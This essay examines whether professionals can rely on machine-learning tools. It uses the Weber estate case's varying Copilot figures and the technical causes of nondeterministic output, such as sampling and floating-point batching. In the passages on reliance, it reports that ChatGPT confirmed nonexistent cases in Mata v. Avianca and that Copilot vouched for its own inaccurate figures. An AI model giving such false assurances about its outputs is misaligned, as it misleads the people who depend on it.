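# Replicability and predictability as conditions for expert reliance on machine-learning systems

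## Professional reliance on a tool

Machine-learning systems are computer programs whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Professionals in law, medicine, finance and engineering use them to draft, calculate, diagnose and predict. A professional who acts on a system's result may later have to justify it to a client, a patient, a court or a colleague. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about what she needs to do that. Some hold that she must be able to get the result again, foresee when the system will go wrong and understand how it reached its output. Others think that a good enough record of past performance, or an answer she can check herself, can replace some of these requirements. A New York court faced this problem in October 2024, in a family dispute over a house in the Bahamas.

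### Matter of Weber

In *Matter of Weber*, Jonathan Schopf (2024), a judge in the Surrogate's Court of Saratoga County, which handles wills and estates, had to settle the accounts of a family trust. Susan Weber had run the trust for her nephew Owen and sold the trust's house on Cat Island in January 2022 for $485,000. Owen objected that she should have sold it many years earlier and invested the money in securities. To show what the delay had cost him, he called an expert, Charles Ranson, who estimated what $250,000 from a hypothetical sale in 2004 would have become in a Vanguard index fund.

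Ranson testified that he had cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. He could not recall what he had typed into it, name the sources it had drawn on, or explain how it works or how it arrives at an output. Schopf then asked Copilot, on a court computer, for the value of $250,000 invested in the same fund from December 31, 2004 through January 31, 2021. It returned $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's number. The same question on two more court computers produced $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000.

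Those three figures lie within about 0.3 per cent of one another, and Schopf granted that the variations were not large. But he was troubled that there were "variations at all", which he thought cast doubt on Copilot's reliability and accuracy as a source of evidence. He did not compare the figures with a value calculated from the fund's published returns, so his test measured agreement between runs (a run is one execution of a system on one input) but not accuracy.

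The record also contained no evidence about Copilot's reliability, in general or for this kind of calculation. Ranson insisted that people in fiduciary services, the business of managing property for others, generally accept such tools for drafting expert reports, but he could not name a publication that supported him. Schopf contrasted the case with *People v. Wakefield*, in which New York's highest court approved the use of DNA-analysis software after a hearing where experts had explained its formulas and the peer-reviewed articles behind it. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that a court should hold a hearing on whether the relevant field generally accepts the method before admitting the evidence.

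The Copilot episode did not decide the case. Schopf had already found no breach of duty, and he had rejected Ranson's damages work on ordinary grounds. Ranson began the damages period more than three years too early and left out the proceeds of the actual sale. He also skipped the analysis he himself called the industry standard, because it would have cost too much.

Eric Goldman, in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, disliked the ruling's "AI exceptionalism." An expert who computes investment returns in a spreadsheet probably has to hand over the file so that opposing counsel can check his assumptions and arithmetic. An expert who asks a chatbot for a valuation should hand over the queries for the same reason. Goldman thought a general reminder to "show their work" would have been enough, with no special rule for AI. He also wondered why the expert needed a chatbot,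 since anyone with a calculator can work out the compound return on a mutual fund. The ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output* quotes him as saying that it makes no sense for an expert witness to outsource expertise to generative AI.

Schopf and Goldman agree that Ranson failed to account for his number, but they differ over why. Goldman attributes the failure to a missing record, which a more careful expert could have kept. Schopf wrote of the "inherent reliability issues" of AI. If he is right, even a perfect record of the question would not have solved the problem, because the same question produced three different answers.

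### Models, training and prompts

How much a better record would have helped depends partly on what kind of thing Copilot is.

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It can be written as $y = f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. A model for chest X-rays might take the brightness of every pixel as $x$ and return the probability of a tumour as $y$. During training, a computer sets the parameters by running the function on many examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjusting each parameter slightly to reduce the difference, and repeating. The parameters normally stay fixed when the model is later used on new inputs.

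Anyone who has to vouch for a machine-learning system's output faces the problem that it is hard to trace how the system produced it. The programmer of a tax calculator can point to the line of code that applies a given rate, but training produces no such line. Mishra's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, describes how a deep-learning model, which has many successive layers of calculation, handles an image. The first layers might work on single pixels and the middle ones on corners and contrasts, and the last ones combine all this into a label. The variables can number from hundreds to trillions, and no human mind can follow that many and their interactions. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, conclude that for deep networks with large training sets, neither users nor developers have a reliable way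 to see how an input led to an output. This problem is usually called opacity, and a system that has it is usually called a black box.

A large language model is a machine-learning model of text. It works on tokens, which are short pieces of text; a common word may be a single token, while a rare word or a long number splits into several. The text that the user supplies is the prompt. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one,

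$$P_\theta(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n),$$

and software picks one token on the basis of those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes fresh probabilities for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. The parameters come from training on an enormous body of writing, in which the wanted output at each point is the token that actually came next, and usually from further training that rewards helpful or correct replies. Products such as Copilot wrap other software around the model. That software may add instructions of its own to the user's prompt, search the web, or hand a sum to a calculating program.

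A dollar figure from a chatbot may come from a formula that a program executed or from a string of probable digits, and the two can look the same on the screen. Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was accurate, whether it was reliable, and whether its calculations were good enough for court. Copilot replied with cheerful assurances and advice to have an expert verify anything important, which he took as a sign that its developers recognise the need for a trained human supervisor. Goldman called the exercise "a bit of a parlor trick". Copilot produced the assurances by the same token-by-token process as the figures, without testing the figures.

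### Reliance, use and trust

Schopf wrote that Ranson had relied on Copilot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports a widely held account of reliance from the philosopher Richard Holton, in which to rely on something happening is to plan on the supposition that it will. A person can do this while doubting that it will happen. A professional who relies on a tool's result in this sense acts on it without redoing the work to establish it independently.

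A professional can use a tool without relying on it. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for relevant cases and then reads each of them in a law library uses the chatbot but relies on the library. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) relied on ChatGPT when they filed citations it had produced to cases that did not exist. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) recounts that when doubts arose, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and received a confirmation. This was further reliance on ChatGPT, because the second query did not check the cases against an independent source. The court sanctioned both lawyers and their firm.

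Ranson's own case is less clear, because he used Copilot to check figures he already had. He relied on it if he treated its rough agreement as a substitute for a second calculation, but not if he would have presented the figures with the same confidence whatever Copilot returned. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI system's conclusion could make people scrutinize its reasoning less. This suggests that professionals may easily overlook their reliance on a tool that confirms what they already thought.

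Most philosophers who write about trust treat it as reliance plus something more. For Annette Baier, the difference is that someone who trusts can be betrayed. A person who merely relies on an alarm clock can only be disappointed when it fails to ring. Trust also decreases as monitoring increases. The more a person checks and constrains someone else, the less she trusts him, though she may still rely on him. Much of using a tool responsibly consists of checking and constraining it, so for these philosophers "reliance" is the more fitting word.

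Researchers on human-computer interaction distinguish trust from reliance. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) follows Lee and See, who defined trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and cites experiments in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how far people relied on AI systems but not how far they trusted them. People can even rely on a system they distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI terrible at mathematics but relied on it anyway, because at two in the morning they had nothing else. A professional with a deadline can likewise file a result she distrusts, and her distrust then does not help the client.

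Relying on a colleague usually involves deference, which means giving her judgement special weight against one's own when deciding what to believe. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) asks when an AI system deserves this. Preemptionists hold that the output of a sufficiently reliable authority should replace the user's own reasons, since mixing in her less reliable judgement could only lower her accuracy. Lange argues that she should instead treat the output as one weighty reason among those she already has, and hold back from deferring when, for instance, the question falls outside the system's validated domain or a comparably reliable source disagrees. His case rests partly on a difference between people and machines. A human expert may be unable to explain a particular judgement, but her colleagues share a framework with her that lets them partly reconstruct it, and they can notice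 when she hesitates or contradicts herself. Many black-box systems give the user neither kind of help. A colleague can also defend her own part of the work in court, but Copilot cannot, so the person who relied on it must answer for its part as well.

### Answerability

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses the philosopher Angela Smith's definition of answerability, under which a person is answerable if others can intelligibly ask for the reasons that justify what she thought or did. The question of blame arises only if her answer fails. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) divides answerability into the capacity and willingness to reveal one's reasons and somebody else's entitlement to ask for them. In Weber, the trustee's lawyers were entitled to question Ranson under oath, and he seems to have been willing to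 give his reasons, but he lacked the capacity to do so. For a professional, then, answerability is a duty to justify a result to the people it affects and to those entitled to review it.

A layperson seldom owes anyone so much. If Owen Weber had asked Copilot about the Vanguard fund out of curiosity and planned his own savings around the reply, a wrong figure would have harmed mainly him. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) observes that the demand to justify one's actions varies with context and becomes strict and codified where the stakes are high, as in legal decisions and safety-critical work. But stakes don't fully explain the difference, because laypeople also make grave decisions with a chatbot's help. A professional acts on behalf of others, who usually cannot check her work and hired her for that reason. A judge or surgeon who acts on her signed report does not redo the work, so several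 people's decisions can rest on one unexamined figure. The client is also paying for her judgement (Ranson's rate was $770 an hour). Goldman remarked that if a chatbot holds the same knowledge, the lawyers can consult it directly instead of the expert.

A professional does not meet the duty just by being right. Karnatak and colleagues point out that a user may accept a correct output because she examined the evidence for it, or because the interface encouraged her to defer. A study that counts only how often people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice will score these two cases the same, but the difference would matter to a cross-examiner or to a patient who wanted to know why she was having an operation.

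### The argument against reliance

A few more steps lead to the conclusion that professionals may not rely on a good deal of current machine learning.

1. A professional may rely on a result only if she can answer for it.
2. She can answer for it only if she can replicate it, foresee the tool's errors and understand how the tool reached it.
3. Opaque, nondeterministic systems prevent her from doing this.
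4. So she may not rely on the results of such systems.

Replicating a result means repeating the work and getting the same result within a stated tolerance. A nondeterministic system can give different outputs for identical inputs. The conclusion is that a professional must not rely on such a system, but she may still ask it for a draft, a lead or a first guess, provided that she then does the work that establishes the answer.

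Schopf never put the argument in this form, but his complaints relate to each part of the second premise. Copilot gave a different figure on each of three computers, the record contained no evidence of when it can be relied on, and the expert could not explain how it worked.

Philosophers have also supported the premise, chiefly the part about understanding. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine a personnel manager, Herbert, who receives a ranking of job applicants from an accredited hiring system. Herbert has read the top ten applications and puts a candidate named April among the best three, but the system leaves her out of its top three. It may have picked up a pattern that he missed, such as that people with her combination of qualifications soon move on to better jobs. April is a Black woman, and the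 system may also be biased against Black women. Without an explanation of the ranking, Herbert cannot tell which is the case or weigh the system's reasons against his own, so his decision is arbitrary either way. Baum and colleagues also argue that nobody can bear even indirect responsibility for a particular output unless somebody was able to foresee it.

They are writing about responsibility in the sense of deserving praise or blame, which they separate from answerability, so their conclusion does not automatically apply to answerability. Herbert's predicament still seems to arise there, however. April can ask him why he turned her down, and if he followed the system, he can only tell her that an accredited system ranked her lower. Much of the dispute is about whether that is a good answer.

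Mishra argues that doctors need no explanation of a model's output either to rely on it properly or to remain accountable for doing so. He thinks a physician should instead know the model's accuracy for the narrowest class of cases that includes her patient, and have a fair estimate of her own accuracy. She also needs a sound policy for when she and the model disagree, which researchers could find by testing different policies against known cases. Wood and Rebera, who write mainly about soldiers, focus on the user's character. They argue that people with well-trained judgement and the minimum knowledge they need of what a system does can use it responsibly without understanding its internal workings.

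A good deal hangs on the word "and" in the second premise. Let $A$ mean that the professional can answer for the result, and let $R$, $P$ and $U$ mean that she can replicate it, predict the tool's errors and understand how the tool reached it. On the strong reading each of the three is necessary:

$$A \rightarrow (R \wedge P \wedge U).$$

On the weak reading any one of them will do, and she fails to be answerable only when she lacks all three:

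$$A \leftrightarrow (R \vee P \vee U).$$

The choice of reading determines how much a critic must show to establish the third premise. Under the strong reading, the critic need only show that the professional lacks one of the three when using a system. Variation like that on Schopf's court computers might be enough if it exceeded the tolerance the task allows. Under the weak reading, the critic must show that she lacks all three, so a system that never gave the same answer twice would still pass if she could foresee its errors. The choice hardly matters for Goldman's spreadsheet, because anyone can rerun the formulas, read them, and see where they will go wrong.

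The framework of Karnatak and colleagues shares the structure of the strong reading but sets different conditions. A system must communicate the limits of its competence, let users inspect and contest its outputs, and treat users and affected communities as people whose knowledge counts. Exceeding one condition cannot make up for falling short on another. Mishra's position is closer to the weak reading, since it accepts measured accuracy where others require understanding. Intermediate views could hold that the conditions a professional needs depend on the task, or on who is asking her for the answer.

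## Replicability: getting the same result again

Schopf's experiment on three court computers was a rough test of replicability. Requiring the same result within a stated tolerance does not specify how much of the original setup has to stay the same or how large the tolerance should be.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) publishes an international vocabulary for laboratories, which distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility by what changes between measurements. Under the JCGM's *Repeatability condition of measurement*, a test of repeatability keeps the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location the same, and takes all the measurements within a short period. A test of reproducibility uses different locations, operators and measuring systems, and the systems may use different procedures. The JCGM's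 *Measurement reproducibility* defines reproducibility as the precision of measurements taken under those conditions. Precision is how closely repeated measurements agree, and laboratories usually express it as a standard deviation.

A chemist who weighs a sample five times in one morning on the same balance is testing repeatability. If she sends portions of it to laboratories in three cities, she is testing reproducibility, and she should expect a wider spread of results because the balances, staff and humidity differ.

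For machine-learning systems, replicability covers both repeatability and reproducibility. Repeatability is agreement between runs with the same input, system and conditions. Reproducibility is agreement between runs on the same question when something changes, such as the machine, the user, the wording or the version of the model. Users of an online service can't always tell which of the two they are testing. If the provider updates the model overnight, someone who repeats yesterday's query is testing reproducibility without knowing it.

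In his test, Schopf kept the wording and changed the computer, but Copilot probably ran on Microsoft's servers each time, so the change may have made no difference. The closest laboratory term is probably intermediate precision, which AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* uses when the procedure and location stay the same but operators, calibrations or measuring systems may change over a longer time. The JCGM advises people reporting such a test to list, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not. The New York Courts' text of the decision gives the exact prompt, but not the version of Copilot, its settings or the times of the queries.

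Other fields use these words differently. In 2019 the US National Academies defined reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and methods, which is closer to what measurement scientists call repeatability. They used "replicability" for consistent results across studies that each collect their own data. Parmigiani (2023), in *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules*, notes that computer scientists reverse the two terms. The Association for Computing Machinery, a computing society, did so until 2020, when it exchanged its definitions of the two. Its definitions depend on whether a different team does the work and whether that team uses the original setup. So a lawyer who reads that a tool's results are "reproducible" learns little unless she also knows what changed between the runs.

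### What has to match

Parmigiani is a biostatistician who works on prediction rules in medicine, such as software that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. He calls a rule replicable if it gives consistent results across suitable studies, each with its own data. No rule performs identically on two groups of patients, so it is hard to define "consistent". He proposes to define it by looking at what the user does with the predictions.

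Suppose a doctor follows up every patient whose score passes some threshold. Each outcome has a value for her: a case caught early is good, an unnecessary follow-up is a modest cost, and a missed case is very bad. Let $U_k$ be the average value per patient in study $k$. The rule is replicable to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ if

$$\max_{k,k'} |U_k - U_{k'}| \le \varepsilon,$$

which means that no two studies differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in how useful the rule was to her.

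The same rule, with the same data, can be replicable for one user and not for another. For example, a rule might miss 10 cases and raise 60 false alarms per thousand patients in one hospital, and miss 20 and raise 50 in another. A user who weighs both kinds of error equally counts 70 errors in each hospital and sees no difference. A user who considers a missed case twenty times as bad as a false alarm gets a weighted total of 260 in the first hospital and 450 in the second.

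Parmigiani discusses a trial of seven algorithms for reading retinal images, which researchers ran at US Veterans Affairs hospitals in Seattle and Atlanta. They estimated each algorithm's value per patient visit, and the estimates differed appreciably between the two cities. The patients were different, and staff at one hospital dilated pupils less often before taking the pictures. Parmigiani separates this kind of finding from validation, which tests whether a rule predicts well enough for its task, so a rule that did equally badly in both cities would still be replicable.

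He writes about a rule's performance over many patients, but the point also applies to a professional with a single output. Whether two runs count as agreeing depends on how she wants to use them.

Some tasks require the output to be identical, character for character, on every run. A lawyer who uses a tool to extract a clause from a contract needs the contract's exact words each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming that involves AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other software. When an agent writes code inside an automated system for testing and releasing programs, users expect identical inputs to give identical outputs. But an agent that came up with the same ideas every time would be a poor tool for brainstorming.

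More often, it is enough for the conclusion to match. A lawyer who asks whether the deadline for a claim has passed can accept different wording on every run, as long as she gets the same date for the same reason.

In other work, only the decision has to match. If an engineer's calculation calls for a beam 287 mm deep on one run and 291 mm on the next, she orders the same 300 mm beam. Results of 299 mm and 301 mm are closer together but would lead to different orders. Some outputs are themselves decisions, so no tolerance can be allowed. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's customer-service agent that, given the same request and policy five times, approves a refund three times and denies it twice. One customer would get a refund while another in the same position would not, and the airline might be liable.

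For some tools the individual answers are supposed to vary, and what has to match is their distribution over many runs. Vanguard (2014), in an annual report on the Balanced Index Fund (the fund in the Weber case), forecast the returns of a portfolio of shares and bonds from 10,000 random simulations. It warned that the results "will vary with each use and over time." A financial planner using such a model doesn't need the same simulated futures twice. She needs the share of them in which her client runs out of money to stay about the same. If the true share is 20 per cent, and the model itself doesn't change, the standard deviation between one batch of 10,000 and another is

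$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{10{,}000}} = 0.004,$$

or 0.4 of a percentage point. That is steady enough for most advice, although hardly any single simulation would ever recur.

A reviewer may also care whether the system takes the same steps each time. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that fills two identical orders correctly, but charges the customer's card before checking the stock in one case and after in the other. The outcomes match, but if the first order were interrupted just after the charge, the customer would have paid for something the shop may not have. An auditor would also find it harder to confirm that the agent follows the company's procedure.

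### The Weber figures

Whether Schopf's three figures agree closely enough also depends on their use. They do not match character by character. If the only issue had been whether the fund would have grown to more than the $485,000 that the house eventually sold for, all three would have led to the same answer. If he had based a damages award on Copilot's figure, the choice of computer would have changed the award by up to about $2,800.

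A laboratory would summarise the spread with a standard deviation. The decision gives the third figure only as a little more than $951,000. Taking it as exactly $951,000, the mean of the three is about $949,427, and the standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2} \approx \$1{,}429,$$

which is 0.15 per cent of the mean.

A laboratory can use this to work out how far apart two results should normally be. If single results vary with standard deviation $s$, the difference between two independent results varies with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$. When the errors follow a bell curve, 95 per cent of differences are smaller than $1.96 \times \sqrt{2}\,s$, or about $2.8s$. Laboratories call this the repeatability limit when the conditions stay the same, and the reproducibility limit when they change. If two results differ by more than the limit, which should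 happen only about one time in twenty, the laboratory has reason to look for a fault. The limit for Copilot is about $4,000, if one treats the three computers as interchangeable.

Schopf's three queries show that the output varies, but they are too few for a lawyer to estimate reliably how much it will vary next time. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the three readings are compatible (at the usual 95 per cent level) with a true standard deviation anywhere from about $740 to about $9,000, so the limit could be as low as $2,100 or as high as $25,000.

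Even a spread as small as 0.15 per cent suggests that Copilot was not calculating the value from published returns, or was not using the same numbers each time. The value of $250,000 in an index fund follows from those returns by arithmetic, and once the share class and the treatment of dividends are settled, there is one correct answer, to the cent. Many routine blood tests vary by several times as much from one run to the next, and doctors still rely on them, but a blood test measures a physical quantity, and some variation in the sample, the chemicals and the temperature is unavoidable.

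Copilot's three figures correspond to growth of between 8.64 and 8.66 per cent a year, so a difference of 0.02 percentage points in the assumed return is enough to produce the whole spread. This makes Schopf's reaction more reasonable than the size of the variation suggests. A tolerance of 0.15 per cent makes sense for an instrument whose errors are understood, but here the variation was a sign that Copilot was doing something other than the expected calculation.

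The three figures also agree much better with one another than with the truth. Vanguard reported that $10,000 in the fund's Investor Shares, the class Ranson used, grew to $19,568 between the end of 2004 and the end of 2014. At that rate $250,000 became $489,200. A later fact sheet, from Vanguard (2025), lists the return for each year from 2015 on. Multiplying through to the end of 2020 gives

$$489{,}200 \times 1.0037 \times 1.0863 \times 1.1375 \times 0.9703 \times 1.2167 \times 1.1626 \approx \$833{,}000.$$

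The court's question covered the period to the end of January 2021. The fund gained only 2.34 per cent in the whole first quarter of 2021, so the right answer is unlikely to be far from $833,000. All three of Copilot's answers were too high by roughly $117,000, or about 14 per cent, which is almost thirty times the $4,000 limit. The choice of share class doesn't explain the error either, since the fund's cheaper Admiral Shares would have reached only about $849,000.

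By the end of 2021, however, the Investor Shares would have been worth about $950,000, and each of Copilot's answers is within about 0.2 per cent of that. This may be a coincidence, or Copilot may have carried the calculation eleven months too far on all three computers. Rerunning the calculation would not reveal a mistake of that kind, because it recurs in each run.

The International Association of Geoanalysts repeats a warning from the measurement vocabulary that people sometimes wrongly use "precision" to mean accuracy. Schopf came close to this mistake when he took the variation in Copilot's results as a reason to doubt its accuracy. He was right to doubt it, but the variation was a much smaller problem than the error. If the three computers had given exactly the same figure, he might have been reassured, even though the figure would still have been more than $100,000 off.

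### Tasks that pass or fail

When the output is a contract, a diagnosis or a working piece of software, a standard deviation in dollars can't measure how much it varies. Researchers who test AI agents usually mark each attempt as a success or a failure and report the percentage of successes. Systems that behave very differently can have the same percentage. For example, an erratic system with an 80 per cent chance of success on every task, independently on each run, has the same 80 per cent accuracy as a steady system that always succeeds on 80 per cent of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

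Two measures with confusingly similar names separate them. The older one, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. The stricter one, pass^k, is the chance of succeeding in all $k$. If a system succeeds on a task with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = p^k,$$

and the score for a whole set of tasks is the average over the tasks. With five attempts, the erratic system has a pass@5 of over 0.999 and a pass^5 of about 0.33. The steady system scores 0.8 on both. A programmer who can run the tests on five drafts and keep the one that works would prefer the erratic system. An airline that wants every customer with the same claim to get the same correct answer would prefer the steady one.

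Outcome consistency, a measure from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, leaves aside how often a system is right and covers only how far its runs agree. For a task with success rate $p$ it is

$$C = (2p - 1)^2.$$

This equals 1 when the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The erratic system scores $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$ on every task, and the steady system scores 1.

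In practice nobody knows $p$, so the Princeton team runs each task five times and uses the observed rate $\hat{p}$. This raises the score somewhat, because a handful of runs can agree by luck. With $K$ runs the expected score is

$$(2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K},$$

so the erratic system would average about 0.49 over five runs. Even a system that succeeded or failed at random, like a coin toss, would average 0.2. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

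The team got the formula wrong at first. Its preprint of February 2026 defined the consistency of a task as

$$C = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})},$$

where $s^2$ is the sample variance of the successes and failures, scored as ones and zeros. For such data the sample variance is always $\frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$. With five runs the fraction therefore comes to 1.25 whenever the runs are not unanimous, whatever the success rate. The score came out at −0.25, and the software raised it to zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same zero as one that succeeded twice. The measure had turned into a count of the tasks on which all runs agreed, and on it the erratic system would have averaged 0.33 instead of 0.49.

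Four readers independently pointed out the mistake, and the final version of the paper corrects it. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, puts the blame on the sample variance, which divides by $K-1$ where it should have divided by $K$. That change would not have been enough by itself. With $K$ in its place, the top and bottom of the fraction become equal, and every split result still scores exactly zero. The corrected formula also replaces the bottom with 0.25, the largest variance that pass/fail results can have:

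$$1 - \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{0.25} = 1 - 4\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) = (2\hat{p}-1)^2.$$

Rabanser and colleagues prefer systems that fail on a fixed set of tasks, because people can do those tasks themselves and leave the rest to the machine. This is a good reason for a professional to prefer the steady system if she can find out which tasks it fails on. If she can't, the erratic system has an advantage that its consistency score doesn't reflect. She can run it five times and take the majority answer, which on a yes-or-no question would be right about 94 per cent of the time. If she runs the steady system five times, she gets the same wrong answer every time on a fifth of her tasks, and she may well mistake the agreement for confirmation.

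Outcome consistency also misses some disagreement. The Princeton website describes it as a test of whether an agent gives the same final response every time, but the formula uses only success and failure, so two different wrong answers count as agreement. Rabanser and colleagues mention a chatbot that New York City set up to advise businesses. Ten journalists asked it the same question and got different answers, all incorrect, so its outcome consistency on that question would be 1.

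## Nondeterminism: why the same question gets different answers

Either Copilot is nondeterministic, or its input differed each time in a way Schopf could not see. Part of the variation in chatbots' answers is deliberate. The rest comes from how computers round numbers and from chance events in training that determine an answer in advance.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model's token probabilities start out as scores. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability is

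$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a number that the operator of the system sets. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, and that at a temperature of 1 they have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent. Raising the temperature to 2 brings them to about 55 and 45 per cent, and lowering it to 0.1 gives the leading token about 98 per cent. At "temperature zero" the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding.

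Developers have reasons to keep random sampling. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which greedy decoding often produced degenerate, repetitive text. As a compromise, many systems sample only from the few most probable tokens, which keeps out bizarre words.

A single draw can change a professional's result. If Copilot wrote its dollar figures as text, without running a calculation, a draw among "948", "949" and "951" at the start of the number would have been enough to produce the spread Schopf saw.

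Sampled results can still be repeatable. A computer's random number generator produces a sequence determined entirely by a starting number, the seed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) compares a language model to a Monte Carlo simulation, like the one Vanguard used for its forecasts. Probabilities describe what the simulation may do, but runs with the same seed give the same result if the program and the arithmetic stay the same. OpenAI lets programmers set a seed, but as Joshi and colleagues note, it promises only "mostly consistent" results. It can't easily promise more because the arithmetic may differ between runs.

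### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. Whenever a sum needs more digits than the format has, the computer rounds it, so the order of addition can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that the AI company published in September 2025, has an extreme example:

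$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

On the left, the 0.1 is lost because the format can't store enough digits to keep it when it is added to a 21-digit number. Usually the effect is far smaller. The company also added eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within about $10^{-16}$ of zero.

This explains why order matters, but not why the order would change between runs. Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of additions at once. Some GPU programs add each partial result to the total as soon as it is ready, so the order depends on which part finishes first. This is a popular explanation for the changing order, but the programs that compute a language model's reply normally don't work this way. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes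 the order to the scheduling of parallel threads, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes that passage as an example of an incomplete account. When the lab's engineers multiplied the same two large tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times, the results agreed to the last bit.

The number of requests the server is handling does change. Servers process requests in batches to save money, and the software divides the work in whichever way is fastest for the size of the batch. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that needs the sum of four numbers. If the request is alone, the software splits the sum between two processors, which gives $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If it arrives with three others, each processor takes whole requests and adds the numbers from left to right, which gives $((a+b)+c)+d$. The two results are equal in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ.

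So a server can be deterministic and still look random to its users. It would return the same replies if it received the same set of requests. But when a lawyer repeats her query a minute later, the server is handling a different number of requests from other people, a number she can neither see nor control. That number can change her answer because it affects how the software divides the arithmetic. The text of the other requests has no effect on her answer.

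Most of these rounding differences have no visible effect, because the most probable token stays the same. They matter when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. Another run of the same question gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent, so greedy decoding picked a different word. The model computes each token from all the tokens before it, so everything after that word could change too.

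Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how quickly answers to the same request diverge. They ran 350 requests one at a time, ran them again on a busy server, and compared the texts. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, but after the first mismatch, most of the texts diverged almost immediately.

Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect on Qwen3-235B, an open model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the engineers switched to programs that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 replies were the same.

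Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The company counted distinct texts but did not check how many of the 80 contradicted one another on a fact, so a biographer can't tell from the experiment how often she would be misled. The experiment does show that she could get different texts even at temperature zero.

### Hardware, precision and long answers

Conditions other than server load can also alter the arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of GPU type (two types), GPU count (two or four), and batch size (three sizes). They also varied the number format. The common format BF16 uses 16 bits per number and cannot represent anything between 1 and about 1.008. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps about seven decimal digits.

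The largest effect appeared in a small reasoning model, which works through a problem at length in writing before it answers. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the twelve conditions, compared with less than two for a conventional model of similar size. Long answers give near-ties more chances to occur, and Yuan and colleagues found that the top two tokens were often very close in reasoning models. In FP32, the reasoning model's accuracy on these problems did not vary.

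With only 30 problems, nine points amounts to fewer than three answers. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point in BF16, although over 90 per cent of its texts diverged somewhere. Most of the different texts must therefore have led to equally good answers overall. That is reassuring for a researcher who compares average scores, but less so for a professional with one problem, because the average can stay stable while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

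She might be able to tell how exposed her own answer is. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities instead of the text, on four models and several kinds of GPU. Rounding moved a token's probability noticeably when it lay between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when it was close to 0 or 1. The formula for the probabilities leads one to expect this. A small change $\delta$ in a token's score changes its probability by roughly

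$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

at a temperature of 1, so the same disturbance has about 25 times as much effect at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.99. Fu and colleagues suggest that one run, with its token probabilities, may be enough to estimate how much rounding could affect an answer. A lawyer could then look at the probabilities behind a date or an amount instead of asking the question fifty times, if the provider shows them to her.

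### Fixing the order, and what it costs

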